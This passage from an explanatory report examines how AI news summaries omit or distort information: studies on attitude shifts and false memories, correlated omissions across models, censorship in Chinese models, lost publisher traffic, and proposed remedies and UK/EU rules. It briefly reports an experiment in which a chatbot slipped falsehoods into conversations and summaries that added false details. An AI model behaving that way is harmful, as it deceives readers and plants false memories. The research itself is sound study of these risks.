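A summary can also change what people think about a subject. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 participants mock pages of search results on four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one that stressed either benefits or harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page.

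People's views moved toward whatever the summary stressed. The table shows how far they differed from the group without a summary, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

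These effects are small. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.25 means that a random person who saw the benefits summary has about a 57% chance of being more favourable than a random person who saw no summary, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect. The table shows a larger effect for the summaries about harms, but the difference between the two kinds was not statistically significant.

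Placing a summary at the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, mainly for summaries about harms, but didn't significantly change intentions or support for policies. People who trusted AI more tended to move further on several measures. Summaries about benefits also had more influence on people who knew little about the issue. This makes omissions a bigger problem, because readers new to a subject are also the least able to notice that half of the argument is missing.

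The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of leaving something out. A summary that stresses benefits makes a case for them and also neglects the harms, and Xu and colleagues compared it with no summary at all. Comparing it with a balanced summary of the same length would show how much influence comes from one-sidedness. The researchers also slanted the summaries deliberately, so the results don't show how often real search summaries slant this way. Still, small shifts could add up if many people read the same summary.

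### False details and missing ones

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) drew attention in September 2026 because it reported both an omission in AI summaries of a video and an effect on the memories of people who had watched one. The researchers did not test whether such omissions changed people's memories.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study that began with two 25-second animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. The clips were nearly identical, except that one had a stop sign and the other a yield sign. The researchers had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarize both clips five times, which produced 20 summaries. Although the prompt asked for at least 300 words, 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details, and many included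 false details, such as extra pedestrians.

The collision is the main event in such a clip, so leaving it out is a material omission. But the 95% rate can't serve as an estimate for news summaries. The sample consists of two short animations, two models and one prompt, and understanding what happens in a video is a different task from condensing a written article, where a reporter has already put the collision in the headline.

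For the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and took a test with two options per question. The researchers had edited the models' summaries so that some participants read about the correct road sign and others about the wrong one. Among people whose summary had the correct sign, 83.6% remembered it correctly. Among those whose summary had the wrong sign, 44.8% did, below the 50% expected from guessing.

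The false detail seems to have replaced one particular memory without damaging the rest. When asked whether the scene took place by day or by night, 96.6% of participants answered correctly. Participants made the same mistakes whether they thought a person or an AI had written the text, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Chatbot conversations can have a similar effect. Hedrih's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* (2026) describes an American experiment in which a chatbot slipped small falsehoods into its conversations. Participants formed more false memories and remembered less of the correct information.

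These experiments show what happens when a summary contains a false detail, but not when it leaves out a true one. To test omission, Sim and colleagues would need a third group whose summary didn't mention the road sign. That group's score would also help to explain the gap between the other two groups' scores, 83.6% and 44.8%. If it were 80%, nearly all of the gap would come from the false sign. If it were 60%, much of the gap would come from the correct summary reminding people of what they had seen. A similar test could leave out the collision, but people who had watched a car hit someone might remember it even if the summary didn't mention it.

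News readers, by contrast, usually haven't seen the event, so they have no memory of it that a false detail could replace or that could fill in a missing fact. If a summary gives the end of the boil-water order as Wednesday instead of Friday, a resident may stop boiling her water two days early. If it leaves out the date, she may notice that it's missing and look it up. If it leaves out the whole order, she goes on believing that her water is safe.

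### What may change over time

A person who reads a digest every morning for a year might learn where its gaps are and make up for them, or might gradually give up other sources. The experiments described here can't show which happens, since none follows regular users for months. The Reuters Institute and Pew repeat their surveys each year, but their published figures track the share of people who use AI, not how each person's habits change.

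The survey that Simon describes gives one sign that people may be dropping other sources. People who used AI for information said that, as a result, they used news outlets less and search engines less still. These are their own impressions, and someone who visits a news site less often may still visit it every day. But if the pattern is real, people can grow more dependent on AI summaries even while the summaries improve.

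Take again the reader who misses only 4% of events, because her digest reports 60% of them and other sources bring her 90% of the rest. Suppose the digest improves and reports 80%. Pleased with it, she cancels her local paper, and her other sources now bring her only half of what the digest leaves out. She misses

0.20 × 0.50 = 10% of events.

In an illustrative example, a reader's AI news digest has half as many gaps as before, but she misses two and a half times as much news because she has stopped reading the newspaper. A reader who kept reading it would miss only 2%. An audit of the digest alone would show an improvement for both readers.

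Researchers could test which case is more common by randomly giving some people a daily digest and leaving others with their usual habits. Each month they would ask both groups about recent events, including some the digest omitted, and record which other sources people still used. The study would have to be fairly large because serious local events are rare. If each person experiences three a year, a group of 1,000 would experience about 1,500 in six months, many of them shared by people in the same town.

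## What changes when a few models filter news for many people

If everyone in a town used a different digest, a boil-water notice missing from one digest would probably appear in several others, and word would get around. If everyone used the same digest, nobody would have anything to pass on. A correlated omission is one that many readers share because their filters use the same model, index or set of sources. The worry about such omissions rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

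1. A few AI systems choose news for a large number of people.
2. These systems tend to leave out the same stories.
3. Their readers have no other route to the missing stories.
4. So nearly everyone misses some important stories at the same time.

AI systems don't yet choose the news for most people. About a tenth of people use chatbots for news in a given week, and very few rely on them as their main source, although many more see AI summaries above their search results. Big national stories also reach people in other ways, so the conclusion is most plausible for local or specialist news, where many readers have no second source.

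### The arithmetic of overlap

Suppose three digests serve equal numbers of readers, and each leaves out 20% of important stories. If the omissions are independent, the share missing from all three is

0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.008,

or 8 stories in every 1,000. If the digests are identical, all three leave out the same 200. Each reader misses 200 stories either way, so an audit of any single digest would give the same result in both cases.

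The difference appears when readers talk to each other. Suppose a reader misses a story and has two friends who each use one of the other digests. If the digests omit stories independently, there is only a 4% chance that both friends missed it too, but if the digests are identical, both friends certainly missed it.

Real digests probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose all three search the same index, which lacks 10% of the stories, and each then drops about 11% of the remaining stories independently. Each digest still misses 20% in total, but the share missing from all three is

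0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101.

The shared index causes only half of each digest's omissions but nearly all of the omissions common to all the digests. Adding a fourth or a tenth digest would hardly help if it searched the same index.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure of this kind of overlap. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. The last column applies this measure to stories.

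| Omissions in the three digests | Missed by each reader, per 1,000 | Missing from all three, per 1,000 | Chance that both friends missed it too | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 200 | 8 | 4% | 1 |
| Half from a shared index | 200 | 101 | 51% | 13 |
| Identical | 200 | 200 | 100% | 25 |

### What research on hiring adds

Much of the theory comes from research on hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, a situation called algorithmic monoculture. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

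Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, using the algorithm can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. When both use it, the firm that hires second often has to settle for the algorithm's second choice. If that firm ranked the candidates itself, its own first choice would often still be available, and would be better on average than the algorithm's second choice.

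Unlike two firms competing to hire the same candidate, two people can read the same news story. But a similar paradox can arise when readers share what they know. Suppose two neighbours each learn of 70% of important local stories from their own sources, independently of each other. A shared digest would give each 85%, so each has good reason to switch. But between them they would know 1 − 0.30² = 91% of the stories with their own sources and only 85% with the digest. If they never talk, the digest is better for both.

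Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share components tend to fail the same people. Systems that shared training data reliably did so on three datasets. Results were mixed for systems that shared a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks), because the method of adaptation mattered a great deal. Two news products built on the same model could therefore omit quite different things.

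Raghavan has since co-written a defence of shared algorithms, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which rejects the common objection that monoculture shuts more people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market the paper models.

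This defence doesn't apply well to news. A candidate who takes one job leaves the others open, but a single story can take a place in every digest. Three digests with five places each could report fifteen different stories or the same five. Hedden and Raghavan consider a similar case, in which firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. They agree that more people would find work if these firms used different algorithms, but object that this assumes extra jobs. That objection doesn't apply to the digests, which already have fifteen places between them.

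Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture can waste information. Several different algorithms can correct each other's mistakes, while a single one tends to favour familiar candidates over those it has little information about. A small local paper with few readers is in much the same position as an unfamiliar candidate. They add that one system could combine many algorithms and do at least as well as all of them used separately, though they are unsure whether this is practical.

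### Do models make the same omissions?

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

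More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. If news digests follow the same pattern, better digests could leave the public with larger shared gaps. If three digests each miss 20% of stories independently, all three miss 0.8% of stories. If each improves to missing only 10%, but they all miss the same stories, that share rises to 10%.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If the firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. The researchers point out that some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. Similarly, news digests will leave out many of the same trivial stories, so overlap is a problem only when the omitted stories matter.

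*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that the paper had compared these answers with answers to unrelated prompts, and that any two answers to the same prompt will have a lot in common. Some extra similarity remained under a stricter comparison. Two summaries of one news article will also look alike whoever writes them, so the models' summaries should be compared with two editors' summaries of the same article.

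Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured variety in the facts that models state. They had 27 systems write about 155 topics, split the texts into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. Their score, borrowed from ecology, is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. A model that makes ten different claims equally often scores 10. If one claim accounts for 91% of the total and nine others for 1% each, the score is only about 1.6, because a reader will nearly always get the same claim.

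Variety has increased over the past three years, but every system still scored below a set of ordinary Google results. Letting the models search the web increased variety, more so for topics about the United States than for those about some other countries. Larger models produced less varied output than smaller ones. The topics were well-documented people and events, so a model could score well on them and still miss the day's news.

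The closest evidence on shared omissions comes from *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, the 2025 experiment in which 13 models wrote ever-shorter summaries of technical texts. The paper compares which claims each pair of models kept or dropped. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more than models from different families, and newer and larger models tended to agree more with GPT-4o-mini. Switching to another company's model may therefore do little to recover what the first one cut from an article.

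*Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (2025) found that all the models it tested often focused on different events than human summarizers did. This finding does not show whether the models focused on the same events as each other.

None of this research measures whether different AI digests leave out the same stories. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 models for solutions to climate change, using 64 versions of the question and 50 repetitions of each. For eight model families, they compared the original model with the version that had received further training to identify which topics gained or lost prominence. Researchers could adapt this method to news by giving each model the same set of the day's articles many times and counting how often it drops each story.

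### How different the products are

AI products differ in the outlets they cite. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed about 24,000 real conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most often, Google's cited the Indiatimes site, and Perplexity's cited the BBC. Models from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58 for similarity, where 1 means that two models cited news outlets in the same proportions.

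Models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99. A reader who checks one of a company's products against another may therefore get nearly the same result from both. For news triage, the number of separate filters is probably closer to the number of companies than to the number of models.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, found little overlap on a wider range of subjects. They compared the 20 websites that each of ten AI search platforms cited most. The average overlap between two lists was 0.201 (shared sites divided by all sites on either list), or about seven shared sites. But six of the ten platforms were Chinese, and the Chinese and English platforms used largely separate sources, so two products an English speaker might choose between probably overlap more.

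AI news products can cite different outlets and still cover the same stories. If one links to the BBC and another to Reuters, both may report the same summit and leave out news from the same village. Two newspapers may also carry the same agency report.

Correlated omission existed before AI. The 24 Iowa newspapers that relied on one Associated Press wire printed nearly the same mix of subjects. Yang reviews earlier audits of search engines, which found that links to news were concentrated on a few popular outlets, whatever the user's identity or settings. If people switch from one dominant search engine to three AI products with different sources, the news they miss might even vary more from person to person.

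Personalization could also lead different readers to miss different things. If one neighbour's assistant favours sport and another's favours health, a story that one digest drops may well appear in the other. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) found that AI-made versions of news items kept about 75% of the information designated as essential, so two people could read different versions of one story and miss different facts. But personalization can't include a page that the index lacks. In the worked example above, 10% of stories would be missing from every digest even if each reader had a separate one.

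Human reporting offers some protection, but less if reporters use the same tools as their readers. The newsroom study distinguishes the sources that exist, those an AI system can retrieve, those it presents, and those a journalist finally uses. A reporter who relies on AI for research may never see a source the system failed to retrieve, so the article will have the same gap as an AI digest. Interviews and local knowledge that isn't online can fill that gap, and one journalist in the study said exclusive reporting depends on them.

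### When a state or an owner decides

Some shared omissions are deliberate. China's 2023 rules require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a state security review, according to IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026). *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused far more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The gap narrowed for less sensitive questions, so technical differences alone can't explain it, but the study doesn't prove that the rules caused it.

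CEIAS, an institute for Asian studies in Central Europe, puts the refusal rates in that study at 30% to 60% for Chinese models and 0% to 3% for Western ones. It also reports that when the Chinese models did answer, they sometimes left out key information. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 646 sensitive topics that researchers submitted to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". A news digest can leave out a sensitive subject without showing an error message, because someone who asks for the day's top five stories hasn't named that subject and the system can choose five other stories.

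Chinese models vary a good deal in how freely they discuss sensitive topics. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights and described extensive documentation. Other models are more restricted. CBS News reported in October 2026 that researchers had found Tiananmen Square to be off limits in Alibaba's Qwen (*Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*). According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and found that they gave balanced answers on only 17% to 41% of them. On the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

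These restrictions can spread beyond the original product. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that DeepSeek-R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to models distilled from it (trained on its output). A news app from another country, under another name, could therefore have some of the same gaps.

American models can also apply foreign speech restrictions. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, ran tests from Australia in which it gave ten commercial models political prompts about ten countries. Fortune (2026) reports that American models sometimes behaved as though authoritarian countries' speech laws applied to users elsewhere. The Board calls this "censorship-by-proxy".

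The Chinese and American tests all used political questions, many about long-standing controversies. They show that training and filtering can make a model avoid a subject, but they don't measure how often a digest omits current news about it.

A company could also change what its summarizer covers by editing its instructions, ranking system or list of sources. There is much less evidence that an AI company has deliberately hidden news this way than there is about Chinese models. Newspaper owners can interfere too, but rivals can check a front page that all readers see more easily than a digest that differs for each reader.

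One update can change the news for every user at once, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose a company with 50 million digest readers adjusts its ranking system to favour outlets with more traffic. As a side effect, its digests now report 30% of local strikes, down from 60%. Each reader still gets five accurate stories the next morning. A newspaper chain would have to change the habits of many editors to have the same effect.

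Central control also makes problems easier to fix. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes every decision. If an audit found that a digest left out local papers, a single update could add them for all 50 million readers.

### From fewer clicks to less reporting

AI summaries could also cause correlated omissions by reducing the amount of news there is to summarize. If people read a summary instead of visiting the newspaper's site, the paper may earn less, employ fewer reporters and publish fewer stories, leaving every digest without the stories that went unreported.

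There is now good evidence that AI summaries reduce visits to publishers' sites. Pew's comparison of searches with and without AI summaries couldn't show how many clicks the summaries prevented, because the two sets of searches differed. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomized experiment that avoids this problem. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, it removed Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of participants in this group and the control group noticed no change or weren't sure.

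On searches that would normally trigger a Google overview, people who saw the overviews clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, 38% less than the 0.61 times for people whose overviews were removed. With overviews, 72% of these searches led to no outside click, compared with 54% without them. The two groups behaved much the same on searches that didn't trigger an overview, which supports the conclusion that the overviews caused the difference. Removing them didn't change how often people searched or how satisfied they were with the results.

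The 38% applies only to the 42% of searches that triggered an overview. The other searches produced about 0.63 clicks each, so the average number of clicks per search was

with overviews: 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63 ≈ 0.53

without overviews: 0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63 ≈ 0.62.

Overviews therefore reduced total clicks from Google to outside websites by about 16%. The loss would grow if Google showed overviews more often. The experiment covered searches on every subject, and the loss might be smaller for news because Google withholds overviews for some breaking stories. The participants used desktop computers, and people may behave differently on their phones.

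The later steps are much less certain. Suppose a local paper gets 30% of its visits from Google and half of its income depends on visits. A 16% fall in visits from Google would then reduce its income by

0.16 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 2.4%.

A newspaper that got most of its visits from search and nearly all its income from advertising would lose several times as much. One with loyal subscribers might lose almost nothing, and another might make up the loss by licensing its articles to AI companies. A newspaper that does lose income can cut printing costs instead of reporters, and another outlet may cover the stories it drops.

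IPPR's *AI's got news for you* (2026) states that AI is beginning to erode the financial incentives to produce news. Agarwal and Sen argue that fewer clicks could reduce the quantity and quality of publishers' reporting, but their experiment didn't measure either. Local newspapers were also cutting staff and closing long before AI summaries existed, so a fall in reporting now doesn't prove that AI caused it. Researchers could compare newspapers that relied heavily on Google traffic before the summaries appeared with similar newspapers that didn't, and count how many original stories each published in the following years.

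An audit of digests alone wouldn't detect the damage, because coverage scores count only stories that someone has written. Suppose a paper publishes ten stories a month about the town council, and a digest includes eight of them, so its coverage is 80%. The paper then loses its council reporter and publishes only four, all based on the council's press releases. If the digest includes all four, its coverage rises to 100%, even though its readers get half as many council stories as before.

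## Ways to reveal or reduce omissions

No summarizer can restore the council stories that a newspaper has stopped reporting. The other losses happen after publication, and each remedy addresses only some of them. Better drafting, for example, can recover a fact from an article the system already has, but not from one that the search never returned.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

A language model can write a different summary each time it runs, so a developer can have it write several and keep the most complete one. Ri and colleagues tested this on political opinion articles. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote nine short summaries of one side's articles on a subject. A second model scored each draft for coverage and faithfulness, and the system kept the one with the best score. In another version, the researchers trained the first model on its own drafts so that it would write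 more like the high-scoring ones.

Human annotators then marked the key points in the articles and checked which ones each summary included. Coverage averaged 35% for a single draft, 41% for the best of nine and 44% with the extra training. Faithfulness also rose, from 64% for a single draft to 67% for the best of nine and 72% with the extra training. The table shows the average number of points per summary.

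| Method | Key points included | Key points omitted | Unsupported points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Three copies of the model debate the summary | 1.37 | 2.97 | 0.74 |
| The model criticizes and revises its own draft | 1.41 | 2.91 | 0.79 |
| Best of nine drafts | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Extra training on scored drafts | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

Even the best method omitted more key points than it included. The model is small and dates from 2024, so current models may do better with a single draft and benefit less from the method.

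Choosing among drafts can't add a fact that none of them contains. Suppose a model includes the end date of a boil-water order in 20% of its drafts, independently each time. The chance that at least one of nine drafts has the date is

1 − 0.80⁹ ≈ 87%.

If the model includes the date in only 1% of its drafts, the chance that at least one of nine drafts includes it is about 9%. Models tend to prioritize very similar facts from one run to the next, so all nine drafts may well omit the same fact. The scoring model could also overlook the gap, since model judges are better at recognizing the more thorough of two summaries than at noticing one missing fact. The method also requires more computation, because the system writes nine drafts and scores each one twice.

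### Summarizing the parts first

When a source includes many speakers, a developer can have the model summarize each one separately before combining the summaries. In the European Parliament debates, this narrowed the gap in representation between early and middle speakers, though partly by representing the first speaker less well.

*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) applies a similar idea to online discussions. The system identifies the topics in a Reddit thread and lists views that agree and disagree on each one. It summarizes each side separately and then merges the two summaries. Users can inspect the views and both summaries to check whether the merged version has dropped an argument.

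The merged summaries scored 85.7 out of 100 for fluency on Grammarly, a writing checker, compared with 88.1 when the system placed the two summaries one after the other. This small difference could be due to chance. Ghosh and colleagues presented the system as a demonstration and did not set out to measure whether merging reduces omissions. Sorting every topic into two sides could also create a false balance, for example by adding an unneeded opposing view to a report that bacteria have contaminated the water supply.

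A digest could choose stories the same way, picking the best local, national and foreign stories separately and reserving at least one of its five places for local news. The boil-water notice would then compete only with other local stories. On some days, though, a minor local story would take the place of an important national one.

### Showing what the digest left out

A digest could also come with a list of the stories the system found and rejected. Readers would see the headlines of those stories, much as newspaper readers see the headlines of stories they skip, but the list wouldn't reduce omissions. A resident who saw "Boil-water notice for Ashby, Holm and Denton" on the list could open the article.

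The list of rejected stories should come from the software's log of the pages it retrieved. If the language model writes the list from memory, it may omit the same stories again, and the reasons it gives for rejecting them may not be the real ones. The log should also record the searches the system ran and any pages it couldn't open. A note that the system couldn't open the local paper's website would be more useful to a resident than dozens of rejected headlines about national politics.

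A list of omitted stories can't include articles that the search never returned. It can also get long. If a system finds 60 stories and reports five, the other 55 headlines might take up 550 words, more than the digest. A developer could hide the list behind a link and put stories from the reader's area first.

Probably few readers would open the log, since people seldom click the links in AI search summaries. But one resident who opened it and saw the notice could tell her neighbours. Auditors could also use the log to find out why a story was missing.

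### Subjects and sources the digest must always report

Readers can make some of these improvements themselves. A resident could give her assistant a fixed list of pages to check every morning, such as the water company's notices, the council's website and the local paper. For each page, the assistant would have to report what was new, that nothing was new, or that it couldn't open the page. She would then have a statement she could check for every page, even when there was no news. A fixed list also avoids a general search for "the news that matters", which can easily miss a local notice.

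The instruction needs a clear threshold, or the assistant will decide what is minor, as ChatGPT did for Bhutani. Asking for "every new notice" leaves less to the assistant's judgment than asking for "serious problems". A resident should also test the instruction occasionally, since an assistant may stop following it in a long conversation.

The main weakness is that she has to know in advance what to ask for. A list that covers water, schools and the council won't help if a chemical plant catches fire. Each subject also adds a line to the digest, even on days when nothing has happened.

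Google's Preferred Sources feature is a weaker version of such a list. It lets people choose publishers they want to see more prominently in search results. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites Google as saying that use of the feature has grown sevenfold this year. Making the local paper more prominent doesn't guarantee that a summary will include any particular story from it.

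### A second tool with a different index

A second digest is most useful when it draws on different sources from the first. When two digests each miss 20% of important stories, someone who reads both would miss 4% if the omissions were independent, but about 11% if half of each digest's omissions came from a shared index.

Two AI tools with different names may share a search index, and companies don't always reveal which one they use. For a few vital subjects, a text alert from the water company or an email from the local paper is a better second source than another AI tool because it doesn't depend on a search index. For everything else, using a second tool takes time because it means reading another digest that mostly repeats the first.

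The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may make alternatives easier to find. It has proposed that Google show Chrome users a screen with 12 search options, which could include AI assistants. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, reports that users on desktop computers and iPhones would be unable to skip the screen and could try their choice for at least a week. The CMA's consultation page, *Google's general search services* (2026), shows that the regulator published the responses in October and was still analysing them. Choosing a new default replaces one filter with another, so users would need to keep using the old one as well to benefit from both.

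### Reading a random sample of rejected items

If a digest keeps a list of what it rejected, a reader can check a random sample. Suppose she reads 60 of the 1,000 items it rejected last month, and none matters to her. This doesn't show that the digest rejects nothing important, because the 940 items she didn't read may include some that matter to her.

Let *p* be the share of rejected items that are important. The chance that a sample of 60 contains none of them is about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

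(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

If more than 5% of the rejected items were important, a sample of 60 would contain at least one of them more than 95% of the time. But 5% of 1,000 is 50, so finding none in the sample is still compatible with about 50 important omissions in a month. A quick way to estimate the 5% limit is to divide three by the sample size (3/60). If one of the 60 items had been important, the upper limit would be about 8%.

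The next table shows how likely the sample is to reveal a problem.

| Important items among the 1,000 rejected | Chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 50 | 96% |

Random checks therefore detect common omissions well but usually miss rare ones. If the digest regularly drops local politics, the reader will probably find out. If it dropped a single boil-water notice, her sample has a 94% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of catching one particular item, she would need to read 950 of the 1,000.

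She can do better by first separating the items about her town from the rest of the list. If 40 of the rejected items are about her town, a sample of 60 from the whole list would include only two or three of them on average. Reading all 40 would take less time than reading that sample and would show her every rejected local item. She could then take a small sample from the rest.

Software should draw the sample, because a chatbot asked for random examples of what it left out may choose items that make its decisions look sensible. She can spread the work out by reading five items a day for 12 days, provided the company doesn't change the system during that time. Because the sample comes from the list, it won't include pages that the search never found.

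### Source labels and collective licensing

Readers can't make AI companies reveal their sources or pay for a local paper's articles. IPPR, the British think tank that audited four AI tools, wants the UK government to act. It proposes standardized "nutrition labels" that show where an AI answer comes from and how it was shaped. It also proposes collective licensing, in which AI companies would pay a wide range of publishers under shared agreements, and public funding for an AI news service led by the BBC. *From Crisis to Renewal*, by the think tank interface, also recommends labels and more public funding for journalism, and suggests possibly making platforms compensate news organizations.

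In response to IPPR, OpenAI said its products already highlight sources and link to publishers, according to Digital Watch's *AI news needs ‘nutrition labels’, UK think tank says*. Links and simple source labels both show which sources contributed to an answer, but not which ones are missing. To reveal omissions, a label would need to include facts such as "BBC blocked" or "no local outlets searched".

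A label that says only that AI wrote the text would probably do little. In experiments by Karell and colleagues, telling readers that AI wrote the text made no difference to what they learned. A specific label about missing sources might work better, but it would need to be tested separately.

Collective licensing addresses omissions that occur when an AI system can't use an outlet's articles. A small paper without lawyers could join a shared agreement instead of negotiating with each AI company. If a company pays every time it uses an article, it has a reason to use fewer sources. A flat fee for the whole collection would avoid that problem, though publishers would then have to agree on how to divide the money. Even a licensed article reaches the reader only if the search returns it and the digest includes it.

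### Repeated independent audits

Auditors who compare digests with local editors' choices would need to repeat the test whenever a company makes a major change to its model, index or ranking system. Human checkers are expensive, but AI judges still overlook too many missing facts to replace them.

Auditors should report results separately for each kind of news, which requires a larger sample of stories. If a digest reports 60 of 100 local stories, its true coverage rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 70%, so auditors could not distinguish a five-point improvement after an update from chance.

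Publishers asked the CMA to make Google pass an independent audit at the start of the CMA's new rules on publishers' content. Google objected that a third-party audit would be inefficient and disproportionate. In its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA sided with Google on the audit and chose to rely on the company's implementation plan and regular compliance reports, due every six months for the first year and then annually if the regulator is satisfied. The CMA can still order an expert report or demand internal information if it has concerns. That power could give an auditor access to records that outside researchers can't see, but the reports will cover compliance with the rules on publishers' content, not how many important stories readers miss.

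### Publisher opt-outs

Opt-outs protect publishers, but they can make omissions worse. IPPR notes that ChatGPT's apparent respect for the BBC's wishes "comes at a cost to the public".

The CMA required Google to offer opt-outs to give publishers more bargaining power. A newspaper that can withhold its articles is better placed to ask for payment. If that payment keeps a council reporter employed, readers may gain more than they lose while the paper's articles are missing from summaries. But the gain is uncertain and could take years, whereas the articles are missing as soon as the paper opts out.

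The CMA also considered whether letting publishers withhold content from AI training would harm quality. It accepted that this was possible but didn't expect a significant effect, partly because Google has a large index and can pay for content. This reasoning is less convincing for an investigation that only one local paper has published.

Few publishers seemed to be using the opt-out in November. Abu-Fadel quotes Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, saying "everyone is holding off". Publishers could see how often their content appeared in Google's AI features but not how many clicks it brought them. Google had until December 3 to give UK publishers the click data.

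Publishers have other reasons to hesitate before opting out. The control covers all of Google's AI search features, so a publisher can't leave AI Overviews and stay in AI Mode. A site that opts out may also lose its place in the Top Stories inside AI Overviews (Southern, 2026, *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*). Google has also reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opt out (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). These pressures may keep more articles available to AI summarizers, but they also weaken the bargaining power that the opt-out was meant to give publishers.

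Google's planned controls for single pages should reduce the conflict, because a local paper could then withhold its investigations but not its boil-water notices.

### What UK and EU rules require

Several new rules affect AI news summaries. The table shows where they stood on December 5, 2026.

| Rule | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| UK publisher requirement | In force since December 3; page-level controls due by March 3, 2027 | Google must offer publishers opt-outs, give them data on how users engage with their content, and take reasonable steps to credit and link to it |
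| UK fair ranking requirement | Google must comply by December 17 | Google must rank unpaid results by objective criteria, give notice of major changes and handle complaints from businesses |
| UK user choice requirement | Proposed | Google would have to show people a choice of search services |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Applies since August 2 | Some publishers of AI-generated text that informs the public must disclose that AI generated it |

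The CMA's official summary, *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), lists five duties, which concern publishers' control over their content, information about how Google uses it, data on user engagement, attribution, and an explanation of Google's approach to attribution. None requires Google to make its AI answers complete or to tell readers what is missing.

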